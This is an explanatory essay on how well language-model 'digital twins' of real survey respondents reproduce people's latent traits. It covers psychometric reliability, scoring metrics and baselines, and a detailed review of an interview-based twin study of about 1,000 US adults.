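# Can language models simulating specific people capture those people's latent traits?

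## Traits, questionnaires and simulated people

In survey research, a digital twin is a language model that receives data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. The data may be only the person's age, sex and political party, or it may include hundreds of survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. Social scientists and companies build digital twins to answer questions that would be slow or expensive to ask people, such as those in a draft survey or about a product that does not exist yet.

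A researcher can easily check a twin's answer to a single question by asking the person the same question. But much of what researchers want to know about people, such as their extraversion or political trust, is not the answer to any single question. These characteristics are latent constructs, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several answers or acts. A latent construct that stays fairly stable in a person over months or years is a trait.

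Traits matter for twins because they show up in many situations. An outgoing person tends to be outgoing at work and at weddings, and will probably sound outgoing when answering a question that no survey has asked yet. A twin that captured this trait could use it to answer new questions that had little to do with its data, while one that only echoed answers to similar questions would get worse as the new questions became less similar. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, list that decline among the things the polling company Gallup means to measure.

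### From ten answers to a trait

Extraversion is one of the Big Five, the most used set of personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. To measure extraversion, a psychologist might write ten statements, called items, and ask people to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. In this example, agreement indicates higher extraversion on seven items ("I start conversations with strangers") and lower extraversion on the other three ("I keep quiet in groups").

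Anna, an invented respondent, answers 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4 to the seven regular items and 2, 1 and 3 to the three reversed items. The psychologist flips the answers to the reversed items, so that 2 becomes 4, 1 becomes 5 and 3 stays the same, and then averages all ten to get Anna's scale score, 4.1. Real inventories work much the same way. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents Twin-2K-500, a public data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Its extraversion score is the average of eight items from a 44-item Big Five questionnaire.

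The psychologist asks ten questions instead of one because a single answer is noisy. One of Anna's two 3s was for enjoying big parties, and perhaps she went to a dull one last weekend, or hesitated between 3 and 4 and picked one. Neither has much to do with extraversion. On a single item, this noise can easily be larger than the differences between people that the psychologist wants to measure. Averaging helps because the noise in different answers is mostly unrelated and partly cancels, while extraversion affects all ten.

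Some made-up numbers show how much it helps. Say that stable differences in extraversion have a variance of 0.4 across a population (variance is the usual measure of spread), and that noise adds a variance of 1.0 to each item. The stable differences then make up 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the variation in answers to one item. Averaging ten items cuts the noise variance to a tenth, 0.1, and leaves the stable part alone, so the share rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%. This share is the reliability of the score:

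$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of stable differences}}{\text{variance of stable differences} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

(The sum ignores Anna's stable quirks. She may love talking to strangers and always dislike loud rooms, which would pull down her answer about parties every time without making her any less extraverted.)

Researchers can't measure the noise in a single set of answers, so they ask the same people again. Test-retest consistency is how closely people reproduce their own answers. Studies of digital twins use it as their benchmark because a twin can't reasonably be expected to match an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. Toubia and colleagues repeated part of their survey two to four weeks after the first round. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, waited two weeks. They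 give several reasons why answers change in that time, including measurement error, the respondent's uncertainty and real change in what the question measures.

Retesting people after a few weeks can expose much of the noise in their answers, but it can't establish a trait. Someone in the middle of a bad month may give the same gloomy answers two weeks apart, and the score would look reliable even though it reflected a temporary state. This is why a trait is defined as something that persists for longer.

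Even a score that stayed the same for years could fail to measure extraversion. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and if agreeing with all ten items counted toward extraversion, these people would get a high and very steady score. The reversed items are there to catch them. To count as a measure of extraversion, a score also has to be related to things outside the questionnaire. For example, high scorers should talk to more people in a week, and their friends should describe them as outgoing. Psychologists call the set of relations a construct should have its nomological net. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) takes this idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl as a starting point for testing twins. Twin-2K-500 lets researchers examine part of such a net in humans. It has 47 measures of personality, cognitive ability and economic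 preferences. When Toubia and colleagues correlated these and five demographic facts with one another, 509 of the 1,326 pairs were significantly related, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

### How researchers build a twin

The description of the person that the model receives is the persona. Park and colleagues built five kinds for each of the same 1,052 US adults, which makes their study a convenient catalogue:

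- A demographic persona lists facts such as age, gender, race and political orientation.
- A self-written persona is a short paragraph in which participants describe their background and personality.
- A survey persona holds a participant's answers to standard questionnaires, among them the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances.
- An interview persona is the transcript of a conversation of about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, on average 6,491 words long.
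- A combined persona contains both the survey answers and the interview.

The interview ranges from the participant's life story to their views on current social issues. Park and colleagues used an existing script, from the American Voices Project, so that they would not unconsciously write questions to suit their own tests.

Toubia and colleagues turn each participant's record into plain text that lists each question, its answer options and the chosen answer. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares the full record with a summary of it, a demographic persona and an empty persona. The empty persona is a useful control because anything the model gets right with it cannot have come from facts about the participant.

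A fair test also has to keep the right answers out of the persona. Toubia and colleagues split each person's record into three files: the persona, the person's first answers to 88 held-out questions, and their retest answers to the same questions. The model receives only the persona.

Researchers must judge how much else to hide. If the persona contains Anna's answers to nine extraversion items, predicting the tenth takes little more than averaging the nine. So when a twin answers a Big Five item, Park and colleagues leave every answer on the same trait out of the persona. For the GSS, they withhold the questions under test, and they dropped from the test any question that overlapped substantially with another GSS question or with the interview. Toubia and colleagues keep the whole personality questionnaire in the persona and hold out questions from classic experiments on human judgment and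 from a study in which people decide whether to buy 40 products at given prices. Park and colleagues therefore test whether a model can infer extraversion from the rest of the persona, while Toubia and colleagues test whether a model that already has the extraversion answers, and much more, can predict how the person behaves on another sort of task.

There are two ways to get information about people into a language model. Such a model computes probabilities for the next piece of text given the text so far, so for a twin one can write

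$$p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{persona}, \text{question})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Prompting leaves $\theta$ as it is and places the persona in the text that the model receives, with an instruction to imitate this person. Park and colleagues do this with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Take the persona away and nothing of Anna remains.

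Fine-tuning changes $\theta$ itself through further training. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights are public, on other participants' personas and their answers to the same questions used in the test. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. The fine-tuned model that answers for Anna still receives her persona, but it was never trained on her answers.

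This makes the two methods somewhat hard to compare. The fine-tuned model has been trained on hundreds of people's answers to this question, while the prompted model has been given none from the study. If the fine-tuned model does better, part of the gain may come from information about how people generally answer the question, rather than about Anna. Fine-tuning can also target groups instead of individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a commercial system from the company Semilattice that sorts people who write public text into some 400 clusters and trains a separate add-on to the model for each. Each person is then simulated with the version for people who write in a similar way.

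### From silicon samples to twins

Twins grew out of work with a more modest aim. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographic data of thousands of real US survey participants into short first-person backstories, which covered each person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. They gave these backstories to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and had it complete the text, for instance with four words to describe Democrats. They called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample".

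The backstories correct for a bias in the model. GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the overall vote is

$$P(V) = \int P(V \mid B)\, P(B)\, dB$$

and Argyle and colleagues take only the first factor, how people with a given background vote, from the model. The mix of backgrounds $P(B)$ comes from a representative survey. The method works as well as the model's picture of each kind of person, and they named the quality of that picture algorithmic fidelity: how closely the patterns linking ideas, attitudes and social context in the model mirror those in human subgroups.

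Each silicon respondent was based on a real person, but Argyle and colleagues wrote that fidelity in this sense "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual". Thousands of Americans fit any backstory of six or seven facts, and the model has no way to tell them apart. Early proposals for silicon samples in marketing were similarly cautious. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) recounts that they centred on preliminary work such as pretests and pilot studies.

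Research moved to specific people in 2024 with the first version of the interview study by Park and colleagues. Twin-2K-500, a data set that anyone can use to build and test twins, followed in 2025. In July 2026 Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers that sells "agentic twins" of consumers, raised 200 million dollars. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) lists the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health, the consultancy Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as clients. Gallup is testing Simile's method on agents that draw on interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, though Marlar and Ritter rule out simulated responses for Gallup's published population estimates.

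These projects build "twins" from very different amounts of information about each person. According to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026), the CVS twins are based on almost 3 million responses from more than 400,000 people. That is fewer than eight responses per person, compared with about 500 in Twin-2K-500. Evidence about twins built from hundreds of responses may not apply to twins built from only a few.

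### Averages, rankings and levels

Saying that simulations "capture" people's traits can mean three things, each harder to achieve than the last. In an invented example, Anna, Ben and Carla have all filled in the extraversion questionnaire, and three different sets of simulated twins have filled it in on their behalf.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
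| Twins that match only the average | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Twins that match only the ranking | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Twins close to each person's level | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Matching a population's averages is the easiest, because errors about individuals can cancel out. The twins in the second row swap Anna and Carla, but their average is still correct. A model could get the average right without any information about these three people.

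Ranking people correctly on the trait does require such information, because something in the persona has to distinguish Anna from Carla. A correct ranking is enough for many scientific purposes, such as finding out whether extraverts change jobs more often, but the scores themselves can still be far off. The twins in the third row rank everyone correctly, but their scores span less than half a point, so Anna comes out as barely more sociable than average.

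Estimating a specific person's actual level is the hardest task, and anyone who wants to use a twin to decide something about Anna herself needs that estimate. A close estimate alone does not prove that a twin has succeeded, because most people score near the average and a guess of 3.0 for everybody would be close for many of them. Anna scored 4.1, but she might well score 3.9 if she took the questionnaire again in two weeks, and a twin that gives 3.9 today could be closer to her stable level than her own first score was.

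## How agreement is scored for a population and for a person

Anna, Ben and Carla rate their trust in the local newspaper as 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Three invented sets of twins answer for them. The flat twins give 4 for everybody, the reversed twins give 6, 4 and 2, and the shifted twins give 3, 5 and 7. Researchers use all the scores in this table, and no set of twins does well on every one.

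| | Flat twins (4, 4, 4) | Reversed twins (6, 4, 2) | Shifted twins (3, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy divided by test-retest consistency | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Exact matches | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Difference of means, in human standard deviations | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation across people | undefined | −1 | 1 |

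### Accuracy

Write $y_{pi}$ for person $p$'s answer to item $i$, and $\hat y_{pi}$ for the twin's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* defines accuracy on an item as one minus the mean absolute difference between the two, taken as a share of the answer scale:

$$\text{accuracy}_i = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}|\hat y_{pi} - y_{pi}|}{\text{range}_i}$$

The flat twins are off by 2 points each for Anna and Carla and exactly right for Ben. Their mean error is 1.33 points on a scale with a range of 6, so their accuracy is 1 − 1.33/6 = 0.78.

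Twins that don't distinguish between three very different people can still score 0.75 because even random guesses earn partial credit. Picking one of the seven answers at random would score 0.65 on average here, which is higher than the reversed twins' score. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore means little without the score of a predictor that has no information about the person, measured on the same questions.

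Answers without an order, such as religious denominations, have no meaningful distance between them, so researchers count exact matches instead. Park and colleagues do this for all GSS questions with fixed answer options, including the ordered ones. An answer that is slightly off then counts the same as one that is far off, and the shifted twins match no one, even though they are the best of the three on accuracy.

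Many studies divide accuracy by people's own test-retest consistency:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the twins}}{\text{accuracy of people's own retest answers}}$$

Suppose that two weeks later Anna answers 2 again, while Ben and Carla both answer 5. Their new answers differ from their earlier ones by 0, 1 and 1, which gives an accuracy of 0.89. The flat twins' relative accuracy is then 0.78/0.89, or 0.88, so one could truthfully report that they are 88% as accurate as the people themselves. The random answers would score 73% on the same measure.

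A ratio of 1 isn't the maximum either. Suppose a person's stable view is a 4, but they answer 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. A twin that always answers 4 misses by 0.67 on average, while the person's own second answer misses the first by 0.89, because both of the person's answers contain noise. A twin can therefore match the retest and still have plenty of room to improve. Park and colleagues preregistered the ratio, but their main text now reports the twins' accuracy and the participants' consistency side by side.

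### Means and spreads

A researcher can compare averages without knowing which twin belongs to whom. To make items with different scales comparable, *Funhouse Mirrors* divides the difference by the spread of the human answers, a measure known as Glass's $\Delta$:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{\bar{\hat y}_i - \bar y_i}{s_i}$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the item mean, the average human answer to the item, $\bar{\hat y}_i$ is the twins' average and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the human answers. The shifted twins average 5 instead of 4, and the human standard deviation is 2, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. (Over many items one has to average the absolute values, or else overestimates on some would cancel underestimates on others.)

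The ratio of standard deviations, $\hat s_i / s_i$, compares how much the twins and the people vary. It is 0 for the flat twins and 1 for the others. A value below 1 means the twins are more alike than the people are.

The twins' answers can match the mean and spread of the human answers but still have a differently shaped distribution. In a town where half the people answer 2 and half answer 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. A town where five out of every nine people answer 4, two answer 1 and two answer 7 has the same mean and standard deviation. Park and colleagues also use the earth mover's distance, which is the average number of steps the twins' answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the human distribution.

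### Correlation across people

To find out whether twins can tell people apart, researchers take one item and correlate the twins' answers with the people's:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_p (y_{pi}-\bar y_i)(\hat y_{pi}-\bar{\hat y}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_p (y_{pi}-\bar y_i)^2\,\sum_p(\hat y_{pi}-\bar{\hat y}_i)^2}}$$

The formula subtracts each group's average first, so getting the average right doesn't raise the score. The shifted twins score 1 even though all their answers are wrong. The flat twins' answers don't vary, so their correlation is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Funhouse Mirrors* counts such cases as 0 when it compares kinds of persona. Park and colleagues leave them out of their averages, which can inflate the score of a model that often gives everyone the same answer.

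Experiments can inflate this correlation. Suppose two people see a sofa at $2,000 and rate their interest 2 and 3, while two others see it at $500 and answer 5 and 6. Their twins answer 3 and 2, then 6 and 5. The correlation over all four is 0.8, but only because the twins reflect the fact that cheap sofas are more appealing. At each price they have the two people the wrong way round. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, therefore subtract the average of each experimental condition $T$ before correlating:

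$$\rho_T = \text{Corr}\big(Y - E[Y \mid T],\; \hat Y - E[\hat Y \mid T]\big)$$

For the sofas, this turns 0.8 into −1.

Mean, spread and correlation together account for all of a set of twins' error, provided one squares the misses instead of taking absolute values. Park and colleagues use a version of this split, which goes back to the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, for personality profiles. For a single item across people it is

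$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_p(\hat y_{pi}-y_{pi})^2 = (\bar{\hat y}_i-\bar y_i)^2 + (\hat s_i - s_i)^2 + 2 s_i \hat s_i(1-r_i)$$

where the standard deviations divide by $n$. The shifted twins' error is all in the first term, the flat twins' in the second and the reversed twins' in the third.

The formula also shows why twins with information about individuals can have larger errors than the flat ones. Suppose twins have the right average and a correlation of 0.2 across people. If they vary as much as people do, their squared error is $2 s_i^2(1-0.2)$, or 1.6 times the human variance. Predicting the average for everybody gives a squared error of only 1.0 times the variance. Twins with a human spread need a correlation above 0.5 to have a smaller error than that. The error is smallest when $\hat s_i = r_i s_i$, which at a correlation of 0.2 means twins that vary only a fifth as much as people. So unless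 twins predict almost perfectly, a developer can't minimize their error about individuals and also match the human distribution.

### Correlation across questions

When twins answer many questions, one can also take a single person and correlate across the questions:

$$r_p = \text{Corr}_i(y_{pi}, \hat y_{pi})$$

This measures whether the twin gives high answers to the questions to which the person gives high answers. It sounds like a good test of how well a model captures Anna in particular. Here are the three people's answers to five statements, again from 1 to 7:

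| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I trust my local newspaper | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Firefighters deserve respect | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| I enjoy waiting at airports | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Parking fines are too high | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| I would pay to use social media | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a large national survey found the same averages, and a predictor gives everyone those averages (4, 6, 2, 5 and 3) as their answers. Its correlation across questions is 0.86 for Anna, 0.85 for Ben and 0.78 for Carla, though it uses no information about any of them. The agreement arises only because nearly everyone gives high answers about firefighters and low ones about airports. A language model could learn these averages from ordinary text and needs no persona to reproduce them.

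This predictor is the item-mean baseline. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compute it by dividing participants into five groups and predicting each person's answer from the average of the other four groups, so that nobody's own answer is used to predict it. For questions with unordered answers, the equivalent is to predict the most common answer for everyone.

The baseline is fair in an evaluation because it shows how high a score can go without any information about the person. It would not work as a product, since it needs human answers to the question under test, and people build twins for questions that nobody has answered yet. Ahn and colleagues mention another team that left out such baselines for this reason.

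The correlation across questions can partly reflect the person. Suppose Anna's twin starts from the averages and moves halfway toward her real answers, giving 3, 6.5, 1.5, 5 and 3.5. Its correlation rises from 0.86 to 0.98, and that rise reflects Anna. But a reader who sees only the 0.98 can't tell how high the correlation would have been with the averages alone.

Few studies compare their predictions with the item-mean baseline. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 tested only averages and 11 tested distributions. The other six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, but none reported that baseline.

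### The same problem in a personality profile

Personality scores have their own version of the item mean. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, for instance, so a typical profile resembles almost everyone's to some degree. In this invented example, the last column gives each person's correlation with the typical profile across the five traits:

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Correlation |
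|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical profile | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | |
| Anna | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Ben | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0.98 |
| Carla | 4.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.61 |

A model that gave all three the typical profile would average well over 0.6 while rating Anna and Carla, who are at opposite ends of extraversion, as equally extraverted. Park and colleagues' main Big Five correlation is this within-person kind. Their supplement also reports the correlation across people, which is 0.56 for interview personas, compared with 0.83 within persons. *Funhouse Mirrors* correlates across people, so its headline correlation is not comparable with their main one. Zhang and Ma scored the same twins both ways and found that correlations across questions were consistently higher than those across people.

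The problem gets worse when the questions have different natural scales. Park and colleagues correlate each participant's choices with the simulated ones across five economic games, and they note that this score mostly measures whether the model predicts which games draw larger amounts of money.

Both studies average the correlations using Fisher's transformation. They convert each $r$ to $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, average the $z$ values and convert back. This gives high correlations more weight, so the average of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.68 instead of 0.55. With only five traits per person, correlations close to 1 are common, and a few of them can raise the average noticeably.

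### Giving people the wrong twins

Researchers can separate how much of a score comes from capturing the individual and how much from capturing the population by randomly assigning each twin to the wrong person and computing the score again.

Swapping answers between people doesn't change the means or standard deviations, because the set of answers stays the same. It also doesn't change the difference between two experimental conditions, as long as the swaps stay within each condition. Wang and colleagues use this to show that digital twins could reproduce a treatment effect perfectly without containing any information about who responded more strongly.

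Pairing twins with people at random makes the correlation across people disappear. For the three shifted twins, it averages exactly zero over the six possible pairings with the three people. In a large sample, almost any random pairing gives a correlation near zero. Ahn and colleagues reassigned twins 10,000 times within each study in one data set, which shows how high a score can get by luck.

When twins are swapped between people, a score loses the part that depended on having the right person. The shifted twins' accuracy falls from 0.83 to an average of 0.65, while the flat twins' accuracy stays at 0.78 because they are identical. The correlation across questions can also persist. If Anna's half-informed twin from the example above is assigned to Carla, its correlation is still 0.59.

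A lower score after swapping twins shows only that the persona contained something useful, which could be just age and party. A stricter test would swap twins only among people with the same demographics. If the score barely changed, the hundreds of other answers in the persona would have added little.

### Correcting for noise

Noise in people's answers pulls correlations toward zero, so even a twin that gave everyone's exact stable level would fall short of 1. The psychologist Charles Spearman's correction for unreliability estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

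$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of people's scores} \times \text{reliability of twins' scores}}}$$

The people's reliability usually comes from retesting them, and the twins' from running the model twice. Suppose the twins' questionnaire scores correlate 0.50 with the people's own scores, the people's reliability is 0.80 and the twins' is 0.95. The corrected correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.95}$, or 0.57. When Park and colleagues ran their twins a second time for 200 participants, the twins' answers hardly changed, so nearly all of the correction came from inconsistency in the participants' own answers.

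The 0.57 estimates how the twins' average over many runs would correlate with the people's average over many retests, so it can't be obtained from a single run of these twins. For a single run, the correction should account only for the human noise, which gives $0.50/\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.56. The two figures would be further apart if the twins were noisier.

The correction also can't show that the stable part of a score reflects the trait. A model that applies the same stereotype to every retired Republican on every run is highly reliable. In people's own answers, the effects of a bad month or a habit of agreeing with statements still count as signal.

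Spearman's formula also assumes that the noise in the twins' answers is unrelated to the noise in the people's. If someone fills in the persona survey and the test questions in the same sitting, a passing mood can affect both, and predicting that mood raises the twin's score. Scoring the twins against the later retest answers reduces this problem, and Park and colleagues did this as a check.

Finally, the correction does not fix a correlation that was already misleading. The typical profile had a correlation of 0.67 for Anna, and correcting for her reliability of 0.81 raises it to 0.74, even though the typical profile contains no information specific to her.

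### Which score for which use

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a collection of eleven tests for simulated respondents, recommends choosing tests to suit the planned analysis. Its example is an electricity supplier that wants to know whether a cheaper night tariff would persuade households to charge their cars overnight. Twins might match the average willingness to switch without separating the appeal of the discount from the effect of having a charger at home, which would give the supplier a poor basis for setting the price.

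For a population mean, what counts is the difference of means. If the twins are the only data, it doesn't matter whether they can tell people apart. That changes when researchers use a small human sample to correct the twins, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, they take the twins' average and add the average gap between people and twins in the human sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - \hat Y_j)$$

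Here $N$ is the number of twins and $n$ is the number of people who also answered. The shifted twins average 5. If only Anna is asked and her answer is 1 below her twin's, subtracting 1 from that average gives an estimate of 4, which is correct. With the flat twins, the same procedure returns Anna's own answer, 2, so the twins add no information to the estimate.

The correlation across people matters even for estimating an average, if researchers use human answers to correct the twins' answers. Wang and colleagues give the largest possible proportional reduction in the variance of the estimate as $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, where $\rho$ is that correlation, $n$ is the number of people surveyed and $N$ is the number of twins. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of twins cuts the variance by only 4%, about the same as surveying 4% more people. At 0.5, the cut is 25%, equivalent to surveying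 a third more people.

A study of polarization, or of how many people hold an extreme view, also needs the twins' answers to have the same distribution as the real people's answers. The ratio of standard deviations and the earth mover's distance measure this, but twins can score well on both even if every twin is matched to the wrong person.

The right score for ranking people is the correlation across people, with condition averages removed if there was an experiment. A constant error, like that of the shifted twins, doesn't change this correlation.

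For a decision about Anna herself, the useful figure is the typical error in scale points, compared with the error of the item-mean baseline and with how much people's own results differ between test and retest.

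## Simulations given a person's interview

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of twins built from interviews, which they first posted in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They have since rebuilt every simulation with a newer model, corrected several errors in the analysis and moved the measure that made the study famous to an appendix. After collecting the data, three of the researchers cofounded Simile, which sells twins of consumers.

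### The interview and the test

A recruitment firm enrolled US adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. In early summer 2024, each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer read out 99 scripted questions, each with a time limit, and added about 82 follow-ups on average. For example, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, the interviewer might ask which trails they remembered.

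The script begins with the participant's life story, then covers family, neighbourhood, politics, health, religion, work and money. Several questions are about distress, such as whether the person struggles with depression or anxiety. The script has no direct question about how outgoing or curious the person is, which will matter for the results on personality.

Participants then completed the GSS, the 44 Big Five items, and several economic games and experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The firm invited 1,458 people back, and 1,052 finished. Park and colleagues also simulated the dropouts, and GSS accuracy was about four points lower for them, so the main results describe the more predictable part of the panel.

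Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 one persona and up to four questions at a time, without any training on the study's data.

To find GSS questions that overlapped with the interview, they compared every GSS question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, first with a language model and then by hand. They dropped 27 GSS questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay, which left 150. With the 27 included, interview twins would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

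### What the 85% meant

The 2024 version became known for the claim that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Park and colleagues divided each twin's GSS accuracy by the participant's test-retest consistency and averaged these ratios, so 85% is not the share of answers the twins got right. In the current text, the GPT-4o twins from the first analysis are 65.6% accurate, participants are 79.5% consistent, and the average ratio is 0.83.

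The ratio looks less impressive next to a predictor that gives everyone the sample's most common answer. That predictor gets 59.3% of the answers right, which is 75% of 79.5%. GPT-4o twins given only demographic personas did worse, at 56.2%.

In this table, the last column shows how much of the distance from the most common answer to the retest each kind of persona covers:

| Predictor | GSS accuracy | Share of the distance |
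|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Self-written persona | 59.7% | 2% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey persona | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview persona | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Simulations given only a person's demographic facts predict that person's answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. Simulations given an interview achieve half of the possible improvement over that guess, and those given both an interview and survey answers achieve two thirds.

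The retest is a demanding standard for a twin to match. For 108 of 131 comparable questions, participants' two-week consistency was higher than the reliability earlier researchers had estimated from GSS panels. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants remembered their first answers, which a twin could not do.

The most common answer is also a baseline that researchers can get from a public survey before recruiting anyone. On the 132 questions that the public GSS also asked in 2022 and 2024, the most common answers from 2022 match 56.3% of participants' answers, while the sample's own most common answers match 57.2%. The GSS matched the participants' overall distribution of answers more closely than any set of twins did. So if a good survey has already asked a question, interviews are worthwhile only for predicting individuals' answers.

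### Who holds which attitudes

Park and colleagues also estimate how well the twins reproduce differences in opinion between participants. They use polychoric correlations, which treat the answer options as coarse measurements of a continuous opinion. On questions with ordered answers, the correlation is 0.57 for interview twins and 0.64 for combined twins, compared with 0.76 when participants answered the questions again themselves. On yes/no questions, the three figures are 0.65, 0.76 and 0.88. So the twins clearly contain information about individuals.

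How much interviews reveal depends on the topic. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means two sets of answers match no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they match completely. For interview twins, κ is 0.46 on facts and behaviours, such as having a supervisor at work, and 0.45 on self-descriptions, such as health and happiness. It is only 0.28 on political attitudes and 0.27 on social and moral attitudes. People's own consistency varies little across these topics, from 0.56 to 0.63. The overall accuracy of 69.4% includes facts that are not traits, such as having a supervisor, so it overstates how well interviews reveal attitudes.

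Survey answers help most on topics where interviews are weak. Adding them to the interview raises κ to 0.41 on political attitudes and 0.40 on social and moral ones. The gain is smaller on facts, where κ rises to 0.49. Survey answers help partly because the persona includes answers to questions very similar to the one being predicted. For example, when the model predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, the persona still includes their view of sex between teenagers.

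In an earlier test with GPT-4o and 100 participants, Park and colleagues withheld the whole block of related questions instead of only the question being tested. The accuracy of survey twins fell from 64.3% to 60.2%, which is close to the score from giving the full sample's most common answer to each question. Interview twins of the same people scored 64.0%. A twin that captured someone's general outlook should have lost less accuracy without the related questions. The test is worth repeating with a current model.

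The survey persona may also reflect participants' passing mood, since they answered its questions in the same round as the test questions. When scored against participants' answers from two weeks later, combined twins drop by 2.1 points and survey twins by 1.6, but interview twins by only 0.9. Combined twins' lead over interview twins shrinks from 3.3 points to 2.2, so some of what the survey answers add seems to be specific to the day.

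There is no sign that the twins are especially good or bad at capturing the lasting part of people's opinions. Park and colleagues sorted 121 of the questions into three groups by how stable the underlying opinion is over two years, according to the GSS panels. The ratio of the combined twins' accuracy to people's own consistency was 0.92 for the least stable group, 0.87 for the middle group and 0.91 for the most stable group.

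Better models have helped only to a limited extent. Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by 3.9 points for interview twins and 4.2 points for demographic twins, so the newer model doesn't seem to make better use of the interview. Much of GPT-4o's disadvantage was noise. It repeated 79% of its answers on a second run, while Opus 5.5 repeated 96%. After correction for noise on both sides, the two models' correlations with participants on ordered questions are nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.66.

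On a subset of 50 participants, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70%, the same as Opus 5.5. The transcripts may be limiting the score, since models from two companies did equally well with them, but both models could also share a weakness.

### Five traits in one person, or one trait across people

For personality, the main text reports a correlation of 0.83 for interview twins and 0.86 for combined twins. These are within-person correlations, and the demographic twins show how little such a correlation can mean:

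| Predictor | Correlation within a person | Mean error in trait scores (scale 1 to 5) | κ on single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean for everyone | | 0.65 | |
| Demographic persona | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Self-written persona | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Survey persona | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Interview persona | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Interview and survey | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Participants two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

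Nearly all of the demographic twins' correlation of 0.73 must come from the typical profile that most people share. The twins have the same average error as a predictor that gives everyone the sample mean, and on single personality items they agree with participants barely more than expected by chance.

The correlation across people is the relevant measure of whether interviews capture traits. For interview twins, it averages 0.56 over the five traits, or 0.61 after correction for noise, compared with participants' own retest correlation of 0.86.

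A correlation of 0.56 is still informative. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the twins' scores would correctly identify the more extraverted of two randomly chosen participants about 69% of the time, compared with about 83% for people's own second set of answers and 50% for a coin toss. Squaring the corrected correlation shows that the twins' scores account for about 37% of the differences between people that remain stable over two weeks.

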